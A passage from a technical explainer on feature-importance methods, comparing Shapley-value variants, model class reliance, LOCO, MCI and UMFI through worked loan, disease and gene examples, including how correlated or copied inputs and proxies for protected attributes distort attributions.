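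Fisher and colleagues instead report how important an input can be across the whole Rashomon set. They first define a model's reliance on an input as the factor by which its error grows when that input's values are shuffled:

MR(f) = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A value of 1 means that shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means that shuffling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) among all models in R(ε).

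For the loan models, their formula for linear models gives a reliance on X1 of 1 + 2a(2 − b)/loss. Model A has a loss of 1, with a = 2 and b = 0, so its reliance is 9. For models B and C it is 3 and 1. If the bank allows only non-negative weights and a tolerance of 0.05, the ranges are:

| Shuffled input | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (age) | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| X2 (age from birthdate) | 1.0 | 9.5 |
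| X3 (income) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| X1 and X2 together | 7.8 | 9.5 |

Every good model relies on income, since the lowest reliance on it is well above 1. The bank can drop either age column, but the last row shows that it cannot drop both, which is easy to miss from the first two rows alone. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, meant to isolate what an input alone contributes by shuffling it only among people who match on all the other inputs. For X1 and X2, conditional reliance is 1 in every model, because people with the same birthdate have the same age and shuffling changes nothing.

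The range depends heavily on the class of models. If the bank allowed negative weights, the reliance on X1 would have no upper limit. For example, it is 289 for the model 12·X1 − 10·X2 + X3. Computing the range is practical for linear models and some more flexible regressions, but Fisher and colleagues describe it as an open problem for neural networks.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They could not examine the COMPAS model itself, so they studied models that predicted its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they studied relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS does, which is hard to check without access to COMPAS.

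### A distribution instead of a range

The endpoints of a range come from the two most extreme models, and those may be in the Rashomon set only because of quirks in the sample. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Donnelly and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this by resampling the data:

1. Draw a new dataset at random, with replacement, from the original cases.
2. Find every good model for the new dataset and calculate how important the input is to each.
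3. For each value k, record the share of those models in which the importance is at most k.
4. Repeat with many new datasets and average the shares.

The result shows which levels of importance are common among good models and stable across datasets. An extreme model that appears in only a few samples has little influence on it.

A drawback of this method is that its result depends on how one counts models. If the class contains only models A, B and C, all three fit every resampled dataset equally well, and a third of them have a reliance on X1 above 3 (ignoring sampling noise). Adding the model 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + X3, with a reliance of 5.5, raises that share to a half, although the data have not changed. The method also has to find all the good models many times, which is feasible for small decision trees but not for large neural networks.

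### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed reporting an ordering of two inputs only if it holds in every good model. This gives a partial order, like the partial rankings for sampling noise, but here the uncertainty comes from the choice of model. Any reported ordering therefore holds in whichever good model the bank uses.

For an applicant at (1, 1, 3), the marginal scores are (2, 0, 3) under model A, (1, 1, 3) under B and (0, 2, 3) under C. Income ranks first in all three, so the bank can safely report it as the top-ranked input. It also ranks first for every model within the tolerance of 0.05, as long as weights cannot be negative. For our usual applicant at (1, 1, 1), models A and C order every pair of inputs differently, so the partial order is empty.

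The method omits an ordering if even one model contradicts it, so a larger tolerance or a broader class of models can only reduce the number of orderings it reports. In the near tie between age and income above, it would rightly leave the two unranked. But it would also leave them unranked for our usual applicant, even though the two age columns total 2 in every model and income gets 1.

### Fixing the units before training

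Developers can also choose the units of explanation before training the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this for Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They want different training runs to share one set of units, so that their explanations at least concern the same things. Researchers can instead extract units from a finished model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to detect recurring patterns in the first one's activity, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds detect different patterns.

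They split 6.6 million documents into about 44 million passages. An existing language model tagged each passage with its topics, tone and purpose. They grouped similar tags, removed duplicates and gave each remaining concept a name and description, which left a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A separate model used this library to label the training text.

Steerling-8B learns to predict those labels along with the text, and its score for each possible output word is a sum:

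score = contributions of the concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts do not account for. The sum is exact because the model computes its output as that sum. Training also replaces random words with a mask, so masking a word to measure its effect gives the model a kind of input it has seen before. This avoids the impossible inputs that are a problem for marginal scores.

A bank could do something similar by requiring its model to compute a single quantity, "age", and use only that and income. Models A, B and C would then all give our applicant 2 for age and 1 for income. The explanation would no longer show which column the bank reads, so the applicant with an error in her birthdate record would not learn whether correcting it would help.

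Even with a fixed set of concepts, two training runs could divide credit differently between overlapping ones, such as sports and football, just as models A and C divide it between two age columns. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender as well, which would make its contribution numerically correct but misleading to a reader. They add training penalties to discourage this and to keep the residual small.

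The method also lowers performance somewhat. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, though those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Developers can also apply the method to an existing model through further training, but Madsen and colleagues say the guarantees are then weaker.

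## How is credit divided between inputs such as age and birthdate?

A bank that keeps both age columns needs a rule for dividing the 2 points that come from age. Common methods give four different answers for model A (2·X1 + X3) and the applicant at (1, 1, 1):

| Rule | Age (X1) | Birthdate (X2) | Income (X3) | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 2 | 0 | 1 | Credit goes to the inputs that the formula uses |
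| Conditional Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | Inputs with the same information share the credit equally |
| Removing one input while the rest stay known | 0 | 0 | 1 | An input earns credit only for what the others cannot supply |
| Taking each input alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | An input earns credit for everything one could learn from it |

The scores for removing an input and for using it alone are based on the conditional value function. With the marginal value function, both methods would give (2, 0, 1), because model A is linear and does not use the birthdate.

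All four answers are correctly calculated, and most are useful for some purpose. An engineer who wants to know which column the model reads needs the marginal Shapley value. A manager deciding whether the bank can stop collecting one column needs the removal score, though that score doesn't show that the bank can drop both. A researcher who wants to know how much a birthdate reveals about the bank's decisions needs the score for birthdate alone. The conditional Shapley value is a compromise, and it is harder to match to a specific question, other than how to divide a fixed total between equivalent inputs.

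### When the inputs are only partly correlated

Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other. For example, the model f = X1 ignores a second input, X2, that has correlation ρ with X1. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The conditional value is 0 when neither input is known, ρ·x2 when only X2 is known (the expected value of X1 given x2), and x1 whenever X1 is known.

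X1 adds x1 if it comes first and x1 − ρ·x2 if it comes second. X2 adds ρ·x2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ1 = x1 − ρ·x2/2 and φ2 = ρ·x2/2

At ρ = 0.8 and x = (1, 1), the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so an input that the model doesn't use gets 40% of the credit. At x = (0, 1), the prediction equals the average, 0, but the scores are −0.4 and 0.4 because x2 = 1 makes an above-average X1 likely and the actual value is lower than expected. The marginal scores are (1, 0) at x = (1, 1) and (0, 0) at x = (0, 1).

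Correlation affects removal scores more severely. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study a global version called LOCO (leave out covariates), which refits the model without an input and measures how much the average squared error grows. Suppose the outcome is β·X1 plus a linear function of the other inputs plus noise. Then:

1. The best prediction from all the inputs contains the term β·X1.
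2. Without X1, the best prediction replaces X1 with its expected value given the other inputs, E[X1 | rest].
3. The two predictions differ by β·(X1 − E[X1 | rest]).
4. The error grows by the average square of that difference, β²·E[(X1 − E[X1 | rest])²].

If X2 is the only other input, the expected value of X1 given X2 is ρ·X2, and the remaining variance is 1 − ρ². The removal score is therefore β²(1 − ρ²), which is 0.36·β² at ρ = 0.8. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, the score is 0 however large β is.

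Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect correlation distortion. They grant that the zero is technically correct, since the bank loses no accuracy by dropping one copy. But they worry that people will take it to mean the outcome does not depend on the input.

They also dispute claims that Shapley values solve the problem. In the global version, v(S) is the reduction in squared error from knowing the inputs in S. If only X1 affects the outcome, v is β² whenever X1 is known and β²ρ² when only X2 is known. The Shapley values are then β²(1 − ρ²/2) for X1 and β²ρ²/2 for X2. With β = 1:

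| Correlation ρ | Removal score, X1 | Shapley value, X1 | Shapley value, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Shapley value of X1 falls more slowly than the removal score, but X2, which has no effect on the outcome, gains whatever X1 loses. The removal score of X2 is 0 throughout. (For d identical inputs, all but one of which have a coefficient of γ, the paper prints a Shapley value of γ²d² for the one without. That is more than the γ²(d − 1)² there is to share, of which an equal share would be γ²(d − 1)²/d.)

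Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms. An input's importance should be 0 exactly when the expected outcome, as a function of all the inputs, does not vary with it. Its correlation with other inputs should not affect its importance. In a linear model, its importance should be β², the square of its coefficient, though they admit that this is debatable. Dividing the removal score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs don't explain gives β² at any correlation below 1. For exact copies the result is 0/0, and they think it makes sense to report that the importance of each copy cannot be estimated. That fits the two age columns, since the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, but it would be little use to an applicant who wants a reason.

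### Impossible applicants or unused inputs

The marginal version of Shapley values runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs, and the conditional version credits inputs the model never uses. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between them a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

One example against the marginal version is a dataset in which X3 is the product of X1 and X2. An applicant with X1 = 2 and X2 = 3 must have X3 = 6, but the marginal calculation might run the model on (2, 3, −1) to find the worth of {X1, X2}.

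The conditional version can credit inputs that the model does not use, and Kumar and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical, while Adler and colleagues want a method to detect such indirect influence.

Removal scores have the same problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a version of LOCO that treats the input as independent of the rest to eliminate correlation distortion, but this version needs predictions for combinations that hardly occur. They simulated an outcome of 5·W plus noise, with another input equal to 3·W² plus noise, so that most combinations of the two inputs were practically impossible. The corrected score was much too low. They call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend dividing the removal score by the leftover variance instead. That score still shows some distortion in nonlinear models.

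The marginal version can also credit an input that the model did not use for a particular decision. The first disease model returns 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and its tree checks for fever first. If a patient has a cough but no fever, the tree returns 0 without checking for the cough. The average output is 20, so the Shapley values must sum to −20. They are −30 for fever and +10 for cough.

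Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) think the cough should get 0 here, as they explain in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*. Their method, Eject, follows the patient's path down the tree, stops at the first question about an unknown input, and returns the average for the cases that reached that point. It gives fever −20 and the cough 0. But its scores depend on the order of the questions in the tree. For a patient with both symptoms, whichever symptom comes first in the tree gets 40 and the other gets 20, so Eject violates implementation invariance. The +10 is also defensible, since a cough raises the risk for patients with a fever.

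### The causal argument for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is correct and not merely convenient. They start by separating an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The two normally match, but a clerk could enter any numbers at all. The argument then runs as follows:

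1. The numbers entered are the only causes of the program's output. How age and income affect each other in the world is irrelevant to this.
2. To measure the effect of some inputs, we should therefore set them to the applicant's values and see what happens to the output.
3. Typing in an age does not change anyone's income or birthdate. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution.
4. The average output is then E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], which is the marginal v(S).

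The conditional version instead measures how the expected output changes when we learn an input's value. Learning that an applicant is old is evidence about her other characteristics, so the expected output changes partly because of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes setting an input from observing it by writing the first as do(X = x).

In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional value function and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that the inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and the approximation right, and they wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" the approximation.

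The argument is convincing if the question is what the program does with its inputs. It does not remove the problem of impossible applicants, because a clerk who could type any age next to any birthdate could type combinations the model was never trained on. It also does not help a scientist who cares about the real characteristics.

### The case for modelling dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) attempted one improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They define v(S) as the expected prediction given only the inputs in S. The conditional average is the natural choice because no other guess has a smaller expected squared error. In the example with ρ = 0.8, somebody who knows only that x2 is 1 should guess 0.8. The marginal version gives 0, as if X2 revealed nothing about X1. Independent inputs are very rare in real data, so Aas and colleagues warn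 that Kernel SHAP can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

They propose four ways to estimate the conditional distribution:

- Assume that the inputs are jointly normal, so that means and correlations are enough.
- Convert each input to a normal scale first, then do the same (a Gaussian copula).
- Use real cases, with more weight on those closer to the applicant in the known inputs.
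- Weight real cases when only a few inputs are known and use one of the normal methods otherwise.

Weighting cases by closeness requires choosing how quickly the weights fall with distance. Sundararajan and Najmi criticized the lack of a clear rule for choosing a matching threshold. Aas and colleagues offer a rule for their weights, a standard statistical criterion that penalizes overfitting. It is slow to compute, and they also tried a fixed setting. If the weights fall extremely gradually, every case counts equally and the method reduces to Kernel SHAP.

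Both groups tested their views on linear models with correlated normal inputs, and each found its own version more accurate. Janzing and colleagues drew random coefficients for models with 3 and 10 inputs and compared each score with the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean; the marginal scores were closer. Aas and colleagues fitted models to data from x1 + x2 + x3 plus noise, with correlations from 0 to 0.98, and measured the distance from the exact conditional Shapley values. Kernel SHAP did well when the inputs were independent but was less accurate than all their alternatives when the correlation was high.

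These results are compatible because each group used its own definition of the correct answer. In a linear model, an input's coefficient times its distance from the mean is its marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore measure how well programs estimate a chosen quantity but cannot show which quantity to choose.

Marginal and conditional scores can differ widely. For the model x1 + x2 + x3 at (1, 0, 0), with all correlations at 0.8, the marginal scores are (1, 0, 0) and the conditional scores are about (1.68, −0.34, −0.34). Knowing that x1 is 1 raises the expected total to 2.6, since the other two inputs should then be about 0.8 each. They are actually 0, their average, so their conditional scores are negative.

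### When one input copies another

Conditional Shapley values give exact copies equal credit because nothing in the data distinguishes them. But people often know why two inputs are identical. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the example of a video and an unauthorised copy of it on the same platform. They think all the credit should go to the creator. Similarly, a weather model deserves the credit for a good forecast, rather than the presenter who reads it out on television.

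Their own measure comes from twin studies. It asks how much an outcome Y would differ if we redrew one factor independently and left everything else as it was:

share = Var(Y − Y') / (2·Var(Y))

Here Y' is the outcome after the redraw. If Y is 2·age + income, and age and income are independent with variance 1, then Var(Y) is 5. Redrawing age changes Y by twice the difference between two independent ages, so the change has a variance of 8. Dividing this by 2·Var(Y) gives age a share of 0.8, and the same calculation gives income 0.2. A column that copies age has no variation of its own to redraw, so it gets 0.

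This seems right for deciding who deserves credit, but it is less useful for finding out how a model works. Viewers get no forecast if the weather presenter falls ill, and a model that reads only the copied column likewise loses the information if that column goes missing.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead adapts the Shapley value by dropping the symmetry axiom. It keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If X1 causes X2 in the example with ρ = 0.8, the only permitted order is X1 then X2, and the scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 0. If X2 causes X1, X2 comes first and gets 0.8, leaving 0.2 for X1. The ordinary conditional scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are the averages of these two results. With no causal knowledge, every order is permitted and the method gives the ordinary Shapley value.

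In the loan example, suppose that clerks calculate the age column, X1, from the birthdate column. Birthdate is then the original and X1 is the copy. The asymmetric scores for model A are (0, 2, 1), which give all the credit for age to the birthdate column, even though the model does not read it. The marginal scores give all of that credit to X1 instead.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that there is no need to give up symmetry. It changes the value function instead, so that v(S) is the expected prediction after setting the inputs in S in the real world and letting their effects follow. Janzing and colleagues also set inputs, but only inside the program, where changing one has no effect on the others. Applying these definitions to f = X1 with ρ = 0.8 and x = (1, 1) gives:

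| Why X1 and X2 are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| X2 causes X1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| A hidden factor causes both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Each influences the other | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The causal version gives X2 credit only if changing X2 would change X1. The asymmetric version cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, because neither input comes before the other in either case. One could combine the two versions by restricting the order in which inputs are added and also changing the value function.

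### What the user has to know

The methods that use causes require more knowledge, which the data alone may not provide:

| Method | What the user must supply about the inputs |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | A sample of cases |
| Conditional Shapley value | Their joint distribution |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | The joint distribution and at least a partial causal order |
| Causal Shapley value | The same, and whether inputs left unordered have a hidden common cause |
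| Priority-aware Shapley value | Which inputs must precede which, and a weight for each |
| Gao and Zhao's measure | A causal graph of all the inputs and the outcome |

The entries for asymmetric and causal values follow *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing both. When a copy is imperfect, Gao and Zhao's measure depends on what the copy would have been if the original had been different, which nobody can observe for the same case. They therefore also assume that a case that would rank high under one value of the original would rank high under any other.

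*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines strict rules about order with weights that make some inputs likely to come later. If the bank does not know which age column is the original but trusts X1 more, it could give X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of 3. X2 then comes after X1 in three-quarters of the orders, and the scores are (1.5, 0.5, 1). As the weight of X2 grows, the scores approach (2, 0, 1). The weight affects an input's score only through its place in the order, so an input that adds something new can keep its credit even if it comes late.

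In a test of the method, eight providers each supplied 100 training examples for an image classifier, and one of them had copied its examples from two others. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. Requiring originals to come before their copies could make the copier's value negative.

They also used census records with 12 inputs to predict who earned more than $50,000. One causal graph specified only that four demographic inputs came before the rest. The other had more detailed relations, such as education before occupation, some of which an AI system had suggested. The scores differed noticeably between the two graphs. Adding or deleting a single arrow in the detailed graph usually changed the scores by less than 5% overall, but a few arrows changed them much more.

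Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity a significant limitation of asymmetric Shapley values. Lee and colleagues reply that some sensitivity is correct. If two people claim the same discovery, the credit should depend on whether one copied the other or they worked independently. That argument is reasonable when the causal arrows are known, but less reassuring when they are guesses. Checking which arrows change the result most, as Lee and colleagues suggest, then seems like a sensible minimum.

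### Protected attributes and their proxies

Suppose the law forbids a bank to base its decisions on age. The bank deletes both age columns and scores people by how long they have been customers. Age and years as a customer have a correlation of 0.8, so this is the earlier example again, with years as a customer for X1 and age for X2. An auditor who still knows everyone's age could calculate any of the following for somebody at (1, 1):

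| Measure | Score for age |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 |
| Removing age while the other input stays known | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley value, with age as the cause | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, with age first | 0.8 |
| Average prediction for people of this age | 0.8 |

The two zeros are correct, because the formula does not contain age and age adds nothing once the years as a customer are known. But people one standard deviation older than average get predictions that are 0.8 higher on average, so an attribution of zero to age does not show that age plays no part in the decisions. If the data also contain birthdate, a zero may not even show that the model ignores age, because the age column also gets a marginal score of 0 when the model uses only the birthdate.

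The classic example of such a stand-in, or proxy, is redlining, in which lenders refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods and so excluded people by race. Kumar and colleagues cite it as a reason to want scores for indirect influence. They class the version of TreeSHAP that follows the tree's branches as conditional, but point out that it cannot provide such scores. A tree contains no information about inputs it does not use, so the method gives those inputs a score of 0, however strongly they correlate with the inputs the tree does use.

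The conditional Shapley value reveals a proxy but understates the connection by splitting the credit. The score also depends on which columns the auditor includes. For model A, age scores 2 if the auditor includes only age and income, but 1 if the auditor also includes birthdate. Kumar and colleagues describe two fairness audits of the same function that disagree for this reason.

Putting the protected attribute first avoids the split, and the causal order is often easy to defend, since a person's banking history can't change her age. A bank still has some room to choose an order that produces a flattering result. In the census experiment, age, sex and race all lost credit when Lee and colleagues made them likely to come later. An auditor could guard against this by fixing the order before seeing any scores and by reporting the average prediction for each age group, which doesn't require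 dividing credit.

A large score for age does not prove wrongdoing either. Income often rises with age, so a bank that used only income would still rate older people higher on average. Income and years as a customer can produce the same score for age, and it is a legal and moral question whether only income is an acceptable reason for the difference.

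## Should adding a copy of an input change its importance?

For our usual applicant, adding the birthdate column lowers the conditional Shapley value of age from 2 to 1, the same as income's. If the bank adds a third age column, such as age in months, each age column gets 0.67 and income ranks first, although nothing about the applicant or the decision has changed.

With k copies of age, symmetry gives every copy the same score, and efficiency makes the scores of the copies and income add up to 3. So unless income's score is negative, no copy can score more than 3/k. A bank could therefore make its use of age look minor by storing age in twenty columns.

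Marginal Shapley values avoid the problem only until the bank refits its model. If it refits with ridge regression, each of the three age columns would also get a marginal score of about 0.67.

Other kinds of score have the same weakness. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) measured the gain of each input to a random forest, averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets. Inputs that affected the outcome ranked highest when all inputs were independent or equally correlated, but inputs with no effect ranked highest when some inputs were more correlated than others.

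Duplication invariance is the axiom that adding a copy of an input leaves the importance of the existing inputs unchanged. In the loan example, it requires a score of 2 for each age column and 1 for income, however many age columns there are. The scores add up to 3 with one age column and 7 with three, so a method that satisfies this axiom cannot also satisfy efficiency.

Whether a copy should change an input's importance depends on what the scores are for. A scientist who measures one protein in five ways would not want the protein to look less relevant to a disease because of the extra measurements. Someone deciding which measurements to stop taking may want redundant ones to score lower. *MCIR* (2026) proposes a score closer to this second purpose. It counts only the information an input adds beyond the inputs it depends on most strongly, so exact copies should get 0.

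### Taking the largest contribution

Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, designed a score for the scientist. It is global and explains the data, not a particular model. Here v(S) is the predictive power of the inputs in S, meaning how much the best prediction from those inputs reduces the average error compared with the best constant guess. Knowing more inputs never lowers it. They propose three axioms:

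- Marginal contribution: an input's importance is at least the amount by which v falls when that input alone is missing from the full set.
- Elimination: removing other inputs from the data never raises an input's importance.
- Minimalism: the scores are the smallest that satisfy the first two axioms.

They prove that only one score satisfies all three, which they call marginal contribution feature importance (MCI):

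MCI_i = max over all S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

MCI scores an input by its maximum contribution, whereas the Shapley value averages its contributions. To see why, let S be the set to which input i adds the most. If we remove every input that is neither i nor in S, then only i is missing from S, so by the first axiom its importance is at least v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). By the second axiom, putting the other inputs back cannot lower it, so every score that satisfies the first two axioms is at least the maximum. The maximum itself satisfies both, so it is the smallest such score.

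The elimination axiom rules out the Shapley value, because deleting two of three age columns raises the score of the one that remains. Minimalism mainly serves to choose among the scores that satisfy the other axioms, since without it one could double them all.

Duplication invariance follows from the formula. A set that contains the new copy is worth the same as a set with the original in its place, so the copy creates no contributions larger than the existing ones. MCI also satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom. Instead of efficiency, it has the weaker property that the scores add up to at least v of the full set.

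### Four copies of one input

Catav and colleagues illustrate the difference with three fair coins, f1, f2 and f3, and the outcome

y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3)

They let v(S) be the mutual information between S and y, which is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about y. Since y is true in 3/8 of cases, there are 0.95 bits to explain. Working out the sets gives:

| Known inputs | v, in bits |
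|---|---|
| f1 | 0.55 |
| f2 or f3 alone | 0.05 |
| f1 and one of the others | 0.70 |
| f2 and f3 | 0.20 |
| all three | 0.95 |

f1 adds 0.55 if it comes first, 0.66 if it comes second and 0.75 if it comes last. The average is 0.65, which is its Shapley value, and f2 and f3 share the remaining 0.30. The largest contribution of f1 is 0.75, and that of f2 or f3 is 0.25, the difference between 0.95 and 0.70.

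With more copies of f1, the scores are:

| Number of f1 columns | Shapley, each f1 | Shapley, f2 and f3 | MCI, each f1 | MCI, f2 and f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With four columns, f1 drops to last place. The Shapley values of f2 and f3 also rise. This is because f2 adds more when f1 is already known, and with more copies of f1, one of them is more likely to come before f2 in the order in which features are added.

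The MCI scores stay the same but are harder to read as amounts. They add up to 1.25 bits with one f1 column and 3.5 bits with four, although only 0.95 bits are available. The scores show that f1 matters more than f2, but not what share of the outcome f1 explains.

### How the maximum rule did in tests

In one test, Catav and colleagues made an outcome equal to 3A + 2B + C, where A, B and C are independent. They recorded twelve noisy copies of A, four of B and one of C. MCI ranked the copies of A first and C last, while Shapley values reversed the order. With so many copies, A was very likely to rank low under Shapley values. A accounts for 9 units of the outcome's variance, so twelve exact copies would each get 0.75, compared with 1 for C. Scoring each input on its own did as well as MCI here.

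The simpler score, which rates each input alone, is not always enough. In a second test, the outcome was the sign of the product of three inputs, so no input helped predict it without the other two, and each scored 0 alone. MCI gave the three inputs equal importance. It was also the only method tested that did not lower the first input's importance after the researchers added two noisy versions of that input.

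Catav and colleagues also ranked 50 genes by how well they distinguished four types of breast cancer in 571 patients. Ten of the genes have a known link to the disease. The ranking quality they report implies that the top five included four known genes under MCI, four when each gene was scored on its own, and three under the Shapley value. When they swapped the other 40 genes for different ones, the order of the ten known genes hardly changed under MCI. The average distance between rankings, where 0 means no change, was 0.03 for MCI and 0.23 for the Shapley value.

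In the preprint of the same paper, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) added three copies of the top-ranked input to the gene data and to six other datasets. That input's Shapley value fell in all seven datasets. The input lost first place in the gene data and in two of the other six, but kept it by a wide margin in another two. The MCI scores stayed practically the same, as they must if the estimates of v are accurate.

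In real data, inputs are more often related than identical. Using records of 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections, Catav and colleagues scored the importance of red blood cell count for predicting death, with and without five closely related blood measurements. Adding the five measurements lowered the cell count's Shapley value by 46% and raised its MCI score by 32%. The elimination axiom allows such a rise, and the cell count may have been more informative in combination with the new measurements. Some of the rise could also be estimation error.

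### Objections to the maximum

MCI may be too high because it takes the largest of many estimates. An irrelevant input's true contribution to every set is 0, but the estimates will scatter around 0. With 1,000 independent estimates and a standard error of 0.01, the largest will typically be about 0.03.

Errors can also go in the other direction, because programs usually try only a sample of sets and may miss the best one. Catav and colleagues prove that MCI estimates get close to the truth with enough data. However, by their formula, a 95% chance that all scores for 50 inputs are within 0.05 of the truth requires more than 44,000 cases. Bounds like this are usually loose, but the gene data had only 571 cases.

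Even exact scores can mislead, because a single favourable context determines each one. Suppose an outcome is true when exactly one of two coins lands heads. The first coin gives no information about the outcome on its own, but it settles the outcome once the second is known, so it gets the full 1 bit. That score has little practical meaning if nobody outside the study will see the second coin.

Harel and colleagues describe a case in which the favourable context makes an unrelated input look important. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum. Doctors recommend gum for earaches, which have nothing to do with cancer. The data record gum chewing and earaches but not smoking. Among gum chewers, people without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earaches help to predict cancer once gum chewing is known. Harel and colleagues also prove that MCI conflicts with averaging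 local scores into global ones.

Suppose gum equals smoking plus earache, where smoking and earache are independent with variance 1, and cancer risk equals smoking. Gum alone explains half the variance in risk, earache alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, since smoking is gum minus earache. MCI is 1 for gum and 0.5 for earache. The Shapley values, 0.75 and 0.25, also credit earache, so this objection is not specific to the maximum. Whether crediting earache is an error depends on the aim. A doctor predicting cancer from these two inputs should use both, but a biologist looking for the causes of cancer would waste money studying earaches.

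### Ultra-marginal feature importance

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, criticize MCI for crediting unrelated inputs, requiring too much computation, and underrating correlated inputs that work together. If two inputs overlap heavily, each adds little once the other is known. The set to which one input adds the most therefore tends to exclude the other, so MCI misses the information they provide together.

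Their alternative, UMFI, removes the overlap first. To score input i:

1. Transform the other inputs so that they no longer depend on i but keep all the information that i lacks.
2. Measure the predictive power of the transformed inputs.
3. Add input i back. Its score is the increase in predictive power.

In the smoking example, removing earache from gum leaves smoking, which predicts the risk perfectly, so earache scores 0. Removing gum from earache leaves half the difference between earache and smoking, which explains half the variance in risk. Adding gum back explains the rest, so gum scores 0.5. Removing age from its copies leaves nothing, so every copy gets the same score however many there are.

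Janssen and colleagues propose three axioms. The first is elimination, which they keep. The second extends duplication invariance from copies to any input computable from the existing ones, and requires copies to get equal scores. The third, blood relation, requires a positive score exactly when an input and the outcome are causally related, meaning that one causes the other or they share a common cause. For example, gum is a blood relation of cancer through smoking, but earache is not.

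They prove that UMFI satisfies the axioms when all the variables are jointly normal, v rises linearly with mutual information, and no causal effects happen to cancel out. But under these assumptions, the mutual information between the outcome and each input alone also satisfies the axioms. That score doesn't depend on the other inputs, so adding or removing them can't change it. The axioms therefore give little reason to choose UMFI over this far simpler method. UMFI does better in cases like the two coins, where the simpler method gives each input 0 and UMFI gives it 1, but the theorem's assumptions exclude those cases.

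The experiments are better evidence for it. Janssen and colleagues simulated four inputs that all affected the outcome. The first two were correlated and had an extra joint effect, and the other two were also correlated. MCI gave all four about the same importance, while UMFI gave more to the first two. In a simulation built like the smoking example, MCI gave more than half of the total importance to two unrelated inputs, and UMFI gave them almost none.

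They then repeated the gene test after shuffling the values of the 40 other genes, so that these could not be related to the disease:

| Method | Known genes above 0 | Shuffled genes at 0 | Spread between runs | Inputs scored within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, sets of up to 2 inputs | 100% | 0% | 6.6% | 130 |
| UMFI, linear regression | 100% | 97.5% | 41.9% | about 4,000 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 100% | 77.5% | 28.5% | about 3,000 |

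Linear regression and optimal transport can both remove the overlap. The test penalizes MCI harshly because it counts even a tiny positive score as a mistake. The methods rank the important genes in a similar order. UMFI's scores vary more, but it is fast enough that one can average several runs to reduce the variation.

UMFI depends on removing the overlap between inputs properly, and Janssen and colleagues report that both techniques failed to remove it on a hydrology dataset with more shared information. Linear regression removes only straight-line relationships. For example, if one input is a standard normal variable X, and the other input and the outcome are both X², the two inputs are uncorrelated, so regression leaves the X² input unchanged. X then adds nothing to the prediction and scores 0, although it determines the outcome.

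### Scoring redundant inputs as a group

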